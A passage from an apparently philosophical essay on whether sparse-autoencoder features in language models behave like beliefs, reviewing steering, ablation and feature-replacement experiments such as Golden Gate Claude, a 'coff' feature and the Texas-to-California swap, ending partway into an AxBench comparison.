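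The feature responds to more than the bridge's English name. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, after deleting any English in parentheses. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average strength of any feature. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. At low strengths, it also appeared on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

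They then clamped the feature to ten times the highest strength they had observed, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum had a more modest effect. Asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model ordinarily answered "Walk", but with the feature clamped it answered "Walk across the bridge".

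Both features were inactive on these prompts until the researchers clamped them, so the labels correctly predicted the features' effects in a new situation.

The code-error feature had more varied effects. It was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python, on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, and on attempts to divide by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. When the researchers clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. When they also made a small addition to the prompt to signal a new line of code, the model rewrote the code correctly, though this result depended on the details of the prompt.

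This is close to the evidence a realist wants. Raising and lowering the feature have opposite effects, which are the ones we would expect if the model took the code to be faulty or sound, respectively. "This code contains an error" can also be true or false, unlike "Golden Gate Bridge". However, the negative setting is artificial, because an SAE's encoder never gives a feature a negative strength. The experimenters subtracted more of the feature's direction than the activation contained.

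### The public demonstration

The same week, Anthropic put a version of the model online for 24 hours with the bridge feature turned up, under the name Golden Gate Claude. If a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that could not wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. It also said it imagined that it looked like the bridge.

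The demonstration added a wider range of examples but no measurements. Anyone could try any prompt, and the bridge turned up in budgeting advice, fiction and self-description. The replies also used facts about the bridge that suited the request, such as its toll, which a simple boost to the word "bridge" would not explain. But the replies do not show which attitude toward the bridge, if any, the model had. A person who kept bringing up a bridge might believe something about it, want to see it, or just be unable to stop thinking about it.

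Anthropic pointed out that it had neither instructed the model to pretend nor retrained it, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change". The experimenters set only one feature's strength, but the change may not have been surgical in Woodward's sense, because clamping one feature can also raise others whose directions overlap with it.

### Why an effect at ten times the maximum is hard to interpret

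These experiments show that adding one direction can be enough to bring a theme into a model's text. The feature may not produce that theme at ordinary strengths, because its effect need not grow in proportion to its strength.

Suppose the bridge feature's strength, *f*, never exceeds 2 in ordinary text, and a later neuron with output ReLU(*f* − 5) promotes the statement "I am a bridge". The neuron's output is zero at every natural strength of the feature. Clamping the feature to 20 raises the output to 15, and the model produces the statement. By the minimal interventionist standard, the feature caused the statement, but it never has this effect without intervention. Similarly, a hormone at ten times its highest natural level can have effects that it never has in a healthy body.

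Alternatively, the feature may have the same effect at ordinary strengths, and clamping may only make that effect easier to see. Amplification alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. Templeton and colleagues also removed features that were active on ordinary text, which tests their normal contribution more directly.

### Strength, capability and off-target effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) measured the effects of steering instead of relying on striking examples. The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology. They multiplied each feature's direction by a steering factor between −20 and 20 and added the result to the model's activations. They tested the model's general ability with MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and its social bias with BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers.

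Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to MMLU scores. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable. The researchers were surprised that the same range held for all 29 features.

Within the range, some features had the effects their labels suggested. Raising the factor from −5 to 5 on a feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50 percent, and doing the same with a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47 percent. Features for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories.

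Other effects did not match the features' labels. A feature active on discussions of gender bias raised the gender-bias score by 10 percent but the age-bias score by 13 percent. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for a feature about immigration. One explanation is that these political views often occur together in the training text, as they do in people. If so, the anti-abortion feature may have a meaningful effect but too narrow a label, and "conservative views" might describe the cause better. Anthropic concluded that there is a disconnect between the contexts in which a feature is active and the behavior it produces, and that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

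Within the useful range of strengths, the rest of the model can also counteract the amplified feature. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while amplifying a feature unrelated to the question. They set the strength separately for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, they amplified a feature for body positions while Llama-3.3-70B explained how to calculate probability. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and began again. The second attempt scored 75.

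Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of responses, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. The off-topic text seems to be the main cause of the restarts, because an unsteered model given such text restarted more often. But the feature was still amplified after the restart, and the on-topic text already written accounted for only about half of the improvement. A realist can easily accept this result, since a strong desire does not always prevail over a person's other aims. The result also means the effect of an amplified feature depends on what else the model is computing.

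### A replication on an open model

Outsiders could not repeat the experiments on Claude, whose activations are not public. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) therefore used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with a public SAE of about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers.

A later steering study reproduced the basic result. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation was stronger the closer a sentence was to the topic. Amplifying the feature brought coffee into the text, and steering in the opposite direction removed it. Steering also worked with more abstract features. A feature for regret and mourning made the model continue a cheerful sentence about summer in a sorrowful tone, and one for phrases such as "would have" filled an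 explanation of photosynthesis with hypothetical statements.

Other features behaved less predictably, as these examples show. The numbers in brackets are steering coefficients.

| Feature's label | Prompt | Unsteered answer | Steered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions of coffee and related terms | My favorite drink is | a margarita | coffee (2) |
| references to the effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | a margarita | coffee (5); hot tea, then coffee (6 and 8) |
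| mentions of tennis and related terms | My favorite sport is | baseball | soccer (1); tennis (2) |
| references to pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | hummingbird | American robin (2, 5 and 10) |
| references to coffee | At a funeral, five people lowered the | coffin | casket (−20) |

The last example undermines the feature's label the most. This feature, from layer 29, is active on the letters "coff", whether they begin "coffee" or "coffin", and suppressing it made the model avoid the word "coffin" while still writing about a funeral. A feature labelled "Morocco" was also active on words such as "morsel" and "morals". In these cases, the feature's causes and effects match each other well, but they share a string of letters rather than a concept. An experimenter who had tested the coffee feature only on prompts about drinks might never have noticed this.

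Ronge and colleagues also found that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it had little effect. Labels were a poor guide for choosing among similar features. The researchers wrote ten terms to match the label of each of the five coffee features in layer 18, but the features did not respond most strongly to their own terms. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but steered the model differently.

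The researchers criticized Anthropic's test of the useful range because a feature could leave MMLU scores intact by having little effect on anything. This is a fair objection to the capability test alone, but Anthropic also found large changes in political answers within the same range, so at least some of its features had an effect.

The evidence from the replication is also limited because the researchers chose individual examples and did not estimate how common the failures are. The tennis comparison is one of the weaker examples because the model samples its words with some randomness and the comparison gives only one continuation at each strength. A slight change in the probabilities could turn "baseball" into "soccer" even if the feature had made "tennis" more likely, as it should. The "coff" feature is stronger evidence because its activations and its steering effects point to the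 same mistake in the label.

### When the effect changes with the strength

A label can also fit a feature at one strength and fail at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers usually test a label by amplifying one feature at one typical strength, which can hide a change in the effect. They studied a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that was active on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added different amounts of the feature's direction while asking the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient. The model's activations at the feature's layer had an average length of about 1,577, which gives a scale for these amounts.

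| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

When the feature was amplified to +500, the model mostly stopped giving disclaimers and described itself as deep in contemplation. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, amplifying it should have kept their rate high. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the feature is usually active, not what the direction does across its range.

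Damage to the text explains part of this result. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of marked repetition, compared with 89 without steering, although the usual automatic checks for broken text detected nothing wrong. Steering a feature of Gemma 2 did less damage. Subtracting 200 times its direction reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent of answers, and every answer was now written in the first person plural, while almost 90 percent remained free of marked repetition. The researchers screened the 50 highest-ranked features of the Qwen model and found no further coherent switch, so there is little evidence that such switches are common.

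Even so, the switches make it hard to treat a feature's strength as the strength of a belief. Someone who becomes more confident of having no emotions should deny having them more often, not start describing a rich inner life. A realist could reasonably answer that the model at +500 is in a state that never occurs naturally, so its behavior there is weak evidence about the feature's ordinary content. But that answer applies equally to the bridge feature at ten times its maximum.

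### Predicting side effects

If some features steer cleanly and others do not, it would help to know which is which in advance. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested 300 features in each of four models, GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added one unit of each feature's direction at the end of many different texts and measured two things:

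- **Stability** is how consistently the feature changes the model's scores for possible next tokens. A value of 1 means that the changes always lie along the same line, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common.
- **Collateral spread** is how many features in a later layer change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the scores.

Duan then tried to predict both from facts available before any steering, such as the feature's crowding (how close its direction is to those of other features), which features tend to be active with it, and how its direction would affect the output scores if no later layers intervened. In all four models, these facts predicted the results better than the feature's frequency or usual strength did. The best single predictor varied by model, and for GPT-2-small it was crowding. Crowded features had more side effects, which makes sense if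 pushing along one direction also pushes along those nearby.

Duan also used the predictions to choose features and tested those features on new texts. In GPT-2-small, features predicted to be clean had an average stability of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for those predicted to be messy. In Llama-3.1-8B the averages were about 0.22 and 0.21, although the group predicted to be clean had less collateral spread. In Gemma-2-2B both averages were about 0.2, and the group predicted to be clean had slightly lower stability.

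The low values in the two larger models matter more for realism than the predictions do. They mean that the same addition to the activation changed the output scores quite differently from one text to the next. This does not refute realism, since the belief that it is raining also affects different people differently. But the variation would support realism only if it made sense given the rest of the text, and Duan's measures do not test that.

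### Random directions of equal size

A sceptic can object that any large enough disturbance changes a model's text, and that experimenters notice the changes that fit their labels. The standard way to test this is to add a random direction of the same size. If clamping feature *i* adds the vector **v** = (α − *fᵢ*)**d***ᵢ*, the experimenter draws a list of random numbers **g** and rescales it to the same length:

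$$\mathbf{r} = \|\mathbf{v}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{g}}{\|\mathbf{g}\|}$$

In the earlier three-number example, clamping "bridges" from 2 to 10 added (8, 0, 0), a vector of length 8. A random vector of the same length might be (0, 4.8, −6.4). Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given feature. With 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 8 typically has a component of only about 0.1 along the "bridges" direction. Adding it therefore moves the activation as far as clamping the feature does, but adds almost none of the feature.

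Early results with this control came from directions that researchers found without an SAE. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) reports that a random vector the same size as a calm-to-anger direction made no visible difference to the kinds of text GPT-2-XL wrote, but one ten times as large did. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a direction for switching a Qwen model from English to Chinese made 99.4 percent of the output Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for random directions of equal size. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a direction for analogies raised the score of a Gemma model's explanations from about 3.2 to 3.9, while random vectors of equal size left it unchanged.

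Paulo and colleagues ran a different version of the control for dictionary features. A strong enough intervention can be easy to describe because it makes the model produce one fixed output, so they compared interventions that changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount on average. They had a language model describe each intervention's effect, and measured how much easier the description was to predict after reading the steered text. The features of a trained SAE scored higher than those of an SAE with random weights, especially when the interventions were strong, so trained features tend to have effects that are easier to describe than equally large effects of random ones.

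Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used random directions to examine damage rather than a theme. When they subtracted three features of the Qwen model at once, some recipes and repair instructions kept their form but filled up with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount. The random directions did a different kind of damage. They reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, as much as subtracting a single feature did, but the model usually kept to its task.

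These results support the realist's reply to the sceptic, which is that random disturbance does not produce specific, meaningful effects. It makes text worse or leaves it unchanged, but it does not make a model write in Chinese or recommend paying a bridge toll. An explanation of the behavior must therefore include the direction of the disturbance as well as its size.

Success at steering is not always evidence that the direction itself has the relevant meaning. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering at a fixed strength with a method that adjusts the strength to the context. Random directions rarely worked at a fixed strength. When the strength varied with the context, on 6 of 11 tasks, including mathematics problems and the detection of toxic messages, they did about as well as directions learned from examples. Some of the information that produces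 the right behavior is then presumably in the rule that sets the strength. The random directions were also poor at detecting concepts, while a good dictionary feature is supposed to both detect a concept and produce it.

The control also doesn't show that an SAE finds the directions the model uses. The directions for Chinese and for analogies outperformed random ones without coming from an SAE, so the comparison shows only that some directions have meaningful effects.

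### Amplification closer to ordinary strength

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, made smaller changes to features that were already active in two small Gemma 3 models answering multiple-choice questions. They looked for features that predicted wrong answers and excluded those that mainly tracked the prompt's format, its topic or the letter of the correct answer. Among other changes, they raised each feature by one, two or four standard deviations, a measure of how much its strength normally varies between prompts. They then measured the margin, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong one.

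As a control, the researchers made the same changes to randomly chosen features that were active on the test questions. This is stricter than using a random direction, because it tests whether the chosen features matter more than other features. When the changes were made across the text of the question or the answer options, the chosen features moved the margin further than the random ones did, and more wrong answers became correct.

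But the answer itself rarely changed, and the direction of the effect was unstable. A feature could favor the correct answer in one version of a question and a wrong answer in another, even when only the format or the order of the options differed. Nourbakhsh and colleagues concluded that the features reflect a context-dependent competition between answers, not the mechanism that produces the errors.

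The result does not directly apply to the bridge feature, since the researchers chose these features because they predicted mistakes, not because they represented a clear concept. An exam answer may also depend on many features at once, in which case changing any one of them would seldom reverse it.

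## Removing or replacing a feature: what ablation shows

Ablation is more relevant to realism than amplification because it tests what an active feature contributed on a particular occasion, rather than what it can do at ten times its maximum activation. Zero is also a more typical value than an amplified one, since most features are at zero on most tokens.

Experimenters can also replace one feature with another and check whether the output changes to match.

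### Removing one feature at a time

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short text in which John says he wants to be alone, ending with "John feels". They ablated each active feature in turn and measured the change in the model's score for "sad" minus its score for "happy". The two features with the largest effects were one for needing or wanting to be alone and one for sadness. So the model had already partly inferred John's mood by the middle of the network, and it was still using what he had said.

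A second prompt, "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", required a longer chain of inference. The researchers compared the correct answer, Sacramento, with Albany, the model's most likely alternative. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The prompt doesn't mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers, so the features for them look like intermediate steps.

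The Lakers and California features were not among the most active, ranking 70th and 97th by strength. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects, so someone who read off the strongest features would have missed most of the causes. When the researchers instead asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect, as we would expect, since the state doesn't matter to the rivalry.

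Templeton and colleagues call the Sacramento example somewhat cherry-picked. With other comparison words, ablation sometimes picked out features related to trivia questions or places in general. On some other prompts, the important features mostly represented the words of the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

Ablating every active feature requires a separate run of the model for each feature at each token. Researchers therefore often use an estimate called attribution:

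$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,m$$

Here *m* is the difference between the two scores, and the gradient ∇*m* gives the rate at which *m* changes as the activation moves in each dimension. The estimate assumes that *m* would keep changing at the same rate until the feature reached zero. In these case studies, attribution and ablation had a correlation of 0.8.

### Small circuits of features

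Ablation can also test whether a few features together account for a whole ability. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how the small model Pythia-70M matches verbs to subjects. They used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", with *m* as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a feature is the change in *m* when it takes the strength *f′* that it has on the other prompt:

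$$\mathrm{IE}(f_i) = m\big(x \mid do(f_i = f_i')\big) - m(x)$$

They estimated this effect for every feature and for the SAEs' reconstruction errors, and kept the parts with large effects as a "circuit". To check a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 parts preserved most of it, while preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison is biased in the features' favor, because some of the parts were reconstruction errors, each a list of numbers that can carry far more information than one neuron.

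The reverse test is more convincing. Ablating a few parts of a feature circuit eliminated the model's performance, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place, whereas getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds of them.

The same researchers then used ablation to remove one kind of information and keep another. They trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They found 67 features that contributed to its answers, inspected each one, and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. They tested the result on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, where the answers of a classifier that ignored gender would match the person's gender about 50 percent of the time.

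| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% |

The researchers used the balanced biographies to help choose the neurons in the fourth row, an advantage they did not use when choosing features. Removing the neurons still worked much less well than removing the features.

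This is good evidence for something like functional discreteness, at least for groups of features. Egan's version of the requirement was that a small cluster of beliefs can change while the rest stay the same, and here information about gender largely disappeared while information about profession survived. The researchers' interpretations of the features also predicted the effects of removing them. But the experiment tested a classifier trained on the activations, and the language model itself might use these features differently.

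### Replacing Texas with California

Replacing a feature can be more informative than removing it. If removing a feature for Texas stopped a model from naming the capital of Texas, the removal might simply have disrupted the model's ability to answer. But if replacing that feature with one for California made the model name the capital of California, disruption would not explain the new answer well.

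In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their 30 million features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate what the model's neurons do instead of reconstructing an activation. For a given prompt, they graphed how the active features influence one another, grouped related features by hand, and then tested the graph by intervening on the original model.

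The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. The features that promote naming a capital hardly changed. When the researchers inhibited those features instead, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

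They then took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and inhibited the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, though those that were not U.S. states sometimes needed stronger activation. Changing the features' content led to the corresponding change in the answer, so the intervention gave fine control over what the model answered.

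The experiment addresses a question like whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the train or the one about the hotel. Claude could have reached "Austin" through its Texas features or through a memorized association between Dallas and Austin. If it relied only on the association, replacing the Texas features with California features should have left the answer unchanged.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph, however, and the replacement does not show how much each contributed to the original answer. To inhibit a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its original strength, which goes further than removing it. This inhibition, together with the added California features, could have overridden a direct route that ordinarily contributed much to the answer.

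The comparison is also inexact because Clouseau's premises are propositions, while "Texas" is a concept. The information that Dallas is in Texas seems to lie in the connection through which the Dallas features activate the Texas features, and the replacement doesn't change that connection. The experiment therefore shows a concept serving as a step in an inference, but it doesn't show a belief serving as a premise.

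Another experiment shows that the effect of changing a feature can depend on where in the text the change is made. The model completed a rhyming couplet by ending the second line with "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. A general push toward "green" would not explain this, since it should work at least as well near the end of the line.

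These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in about half of the poems.

### Two features that each suffice

An invented example shows how ablating one feature at a time can miss both causes of an output. Suppose a model has to continue a detective story with either "lying" or "honest". It has one feature for the train's being out of service and another for the hotel's being closed, both with a strength of 2. Two later neurons use the sum of the strengths, *s*, to set the score for "lying":

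$$\text{score} = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$$

The score for "lying" rises with *s* until it reaches 2 and then stays there. The score for "honest" is always 1, so the probability of "lying" is e^score / (e^score + e¹).

| Features removed | *s* | Score for "lying" | Probability of "lying" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.73 |
| Train | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0.73 |
| Hotel | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0.73 |
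| Both | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.27 |

Removing either feature alone changes nothing, although together they make the difference between "lying" and "honest". Attribution fails in the same way. When *s* is 4, a slight change in either feature leaves the score at 2, so both attributions are zero. A researcher who used attribution to choose which features to ablate would therefore discard both.

Restoring features one at a time solves the problem. When both have been removed, putting either one back raises the score from 0 to 2. The opposite error can occur when both features are needed, for example if the score is ReLU(*s* − 2). Removing either one then lowers the score from 2 to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole effect, but restoring either one alone does nothing. Experimenters who both remove and restore features can tell these cases apart.

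In this example, both features are fully active from the start, whereas Clouseau's backup belief was dormant. If the hotel feature has the same strength before and after the train feature is removed, it was active all along. If its strength rises from zero, it was a backup.

### Later layers that compensate

The backup can also be in a later layer. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studies a task in GPT-2 Small whose mechanism was already known from other researchers' work. Given a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model has to answer "Mary". Three attention heads, parts of the network that move information between tokens, copy the correct name to the output. Eight "backup" heads take over when experimenters disable the main ones.

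Suppose a feature adds 3 to the score for the correct answer, and a later head adds nothing while the feature is active but adds 2.5 when it is absent. Removing the feature lowers the score only from 3 to 2.5, so the feature seems to have contributed 0.5.

To correct for this, an experimenter can hold the later head fixed:

1. Run the model normally and record the head's output, which is 0.
2. Run it again without the feature, and reset the head's output to the recorded value.
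3. Compare the scores. This time the score falls from 3 to 0, so the feature's contribution was 3.

The uncorrected result is useful in practice because it shows how the model would behave without the feature. The corrected result is more relevant to individual efficacy, because the head contributed nothing in the original run.

But experimenters cannot simply freeze everything after the feature, because its ordinary effects also pass through later parts of the network. In the Dallas example, freezing the features that promote "Austin" would make the Texas features seem irrelevant. Experimenters therefore need to know which later parts are backups and which carry the feature's ordinary effects. Freezing can also put the model in a state that never occurs naturally, with the feature gone and the rest of the network behaving as though it were still present.

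Lindsey and colleagues hold part of the network fixed when they intervene, so some of the changes they observe in other features match the graph automatically, whether or not the model works that way. They therefore treat the effect on the model's final output as the most important check.

### When removal changes nothing

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, reports a case in which removing a feature never changed the network's decision. Sharma trained an image classifier to recognize 70 families of aircraft, which it did with 92.2 percent accuracy, and trained an SAE on its last layer of visual activations, which cover a grid of 49 positions in the image. Sharma chose eight features with recognizable themes, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 image patches where it was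 most active.

| Change | Drop in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove a random feature at all 49 positions | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur the area where the feature is most active | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Later layers are unlikely to have compensated, because after this point the network only averages the 49 positions and classifies the result. Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for each aircraft is spread over many features and positions. Blurring an area destroys all the evidence there, whereas removing a feature takes away only one part of it.

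The predicted class is also too coarse a measure to show that the features did nothing. Blurring reduced the correct class's lead over its nearest rival by 4.9 points on average, and most predictions still did not change. Removing a feature reduced the lead by only about 0.1, so it was unlikely to change many predictions, but removing a random feature reduced it by only about 0.001. A realist could say that each feature contributed to the lead even if removing it rarely changed the prediction, though each contribution seems to have been small.

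A dictionary may also divide a concept among several features. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary and eleven more specific ones in their largest. Removing one of the eleven might have little effect because the other ten remain, even if the model would behave differently without the concept. A null result is therefore weak evidence that a feature is inert, and even weaker evidence that the concept in its label is inert. The evidence would be stronger if the experimenter had also removed related features together, checked for backups and measured small changes in the scores.

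### When reconstruction error looks like an effect

An experimenter can mistake the SAE's reconstruction error for an effect of the feature. Suppose a model normally scores "Mary" 3.3 points higher than "John". The gap falls to 2.0 points with the SAE's reconstruction, and to 1.9 when the experimenter also removes one feature from it. Removing the feature causes only 0.1 of the 1.4-point drop, and the reconstruction error causes the other 1.3.

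The distortion can be large even when the error is small. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used, the errors accounted for only 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations, but removing the errors from the main stream of activations between layers severely disrupted the model.

One remedy is to compare two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without, as Sharma did. The comparison is fair, but reconstruction somewhat degrades the model in both runs. Another remedy is to add the reconstruction error back in both runs, which keeps the model closer to its ordinary state. But if the SAE captured only part of a concept, the rest is in the error, and removing the feature leaves it there. The second method can therefore underestimate how much the model relies on the concept.

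Makelov and colleagues tested how much of the relevant information a dictionary captures. For sufficiency, they replaced the activations in important parts of GPT-2 Small with their reconstructions and checked whether the model could still prefer "Mary" to "John". For necessity, they kept only the average activation and the error:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \bar{\mathbf{x}} + (\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

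where **x̄** is the average over the task's prompts. If the features contain everything the model needs for the task, its performance should fall as far as it would with the average alone. If performance stays higher, the error must contain useful information.

SAEs trained on the task's own prompts did well on both tests, but those trained on general text did not. The researchers also built a dictionary by hand, using what they knew about the task. For example, they averaged the activations on prompts where the answer was "Mary" and subtracted the average over all prompts. This dictionary passed both tests and let them change one fact about the sentence, such as which name was the answer, while largely preserving the others.

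The success of the handmade dictionary is encouraging for a realist because it means the model has states that experimenters can change separately. But it also means that a general-purpose SAE can miss those states, so a failed ablation may reveal a fault in the SAE's dictionary rather than a lack of discrete causes in the model.

### One feature with different effects

Even when removing a feature has a clear effect, that effect may differ from one text to the next. Hoang and colleagues examined this in Gemma-2-2B with three kinds of SAE. Four of their tasks required the model to follow a pattern set by the prompt, such as copying the word that had followed an earlier sequence or applying a rule about invented categories. For each task, they selected the features that were active on at least 90 percent of the examples.

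They first removed all the features in each set at once. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. In one task, removing nine features reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6 percent on average. This control matters because a feature that is nearly always active is rarely zero, so setting any such feature to zero might disrupt the model.

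The researchers then removed features one at a time in many contexts and compared how this changed the scores of possible next tokens. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction from the activation, but later layers can turn this into different changes in the output. Only three of the 239 features selected from the four tasks changed the scores in a consistent direction. Among features involved in recalling which country a city is in, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data did so, although between 14 and 36 percent, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually involving a few directions.

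The variation makes sense for the pattern-following features, because a feature that helps the model copy should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The drops in accuracy support this reading, since the correct word differed from prompt to prompt and the features, as a group, helped with whichever word was correct. Such a feature resembles a rule of inference more than a belief, because it contributes to the conclusion without having the conclusion's content.

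The factual features are harder for a realist to explain. If a feature means "France", we might expect removing it to lower the scores of words connected with France wherever it is active. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the wording of the prompt, so that removing such a feature may favor a rival country in one sentence and a different language in another. Both changes would fit the feature's meaning, but they measured the directions of the effects and did not check whether each one fitted the label.

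### Which causal claims these experiments support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish claims by the evidence they need, following Judea Pearl. They use a model's refusal to answer harmful requests as an example:

- **Association:** an activation predicts whether the model will refuse. Observation is enough to establish this.
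- **Intervention:** changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. Ablation and steering can establish this for the prompts tested.
- **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse. This also requires an account of what else stays the same.

On this view, an ablation experiment typically shows an average effect over a set of prompts. It doesn't show that the feature was necessary on each prompt, that no other feature could have produced the same effect, or that the effect will recur on different prompts. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as asserting more than their evidence supported. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

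A claim of individual efficacy is counterfactual, since it concerns what caused one action on one occasion. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims exceptionally difficult to establish. They are less difficult in one respect for language models, because an experimenter can run the same network on the same prompt twice and change a single number, which nobody can do with Alice or Clouseau. This settles what the model would have done with that number changed. But "without the feature" can describe several different changes, and in the detective story they lead to opposite conclusions. Removing the train feature changes the outcome if the hotel feature is held at zero, but not if it is left at 2.

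## Steering with features compared with simpler methods

Amplifying a feature can change a model's text as the feature's label predicts, but other ways of producing the same change often work better. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared features with several alternatives on 500 concepts in *AxBench*, which they subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". A sceptic could take this as evidence that features are not the causes they seem to be. The strength of that evidence depends on what the benchmark measures, which features it includes, and what we can infer from one intervention working better than another.

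### The AxBench comparison

The 500 concepts are existing labels of SAE features. Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. For every concept, another language model wrote some texts that contained it and some that did not. The researchers used these texts to compute the difference-in-means and train the probe. The SAE needed no such examples, because each label already belonged to one of its features.

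One of the benchmark's two halves tests detection. Each method scores new texts for whether they contain the concept, and its result is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing therefore gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

In the steering half, Gemma answers ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept while the experimenters add a method's direction to its activations. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, instruction-following and fluency. The experimenters choose the steering strength for each concept using half of the ten instructions and report the score on the other half. For the prompting baseline, a language model writes a prompt telling Gemma to work the concept into its answers, even where it is out of place, and the experimenters add no direction.

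| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.894 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
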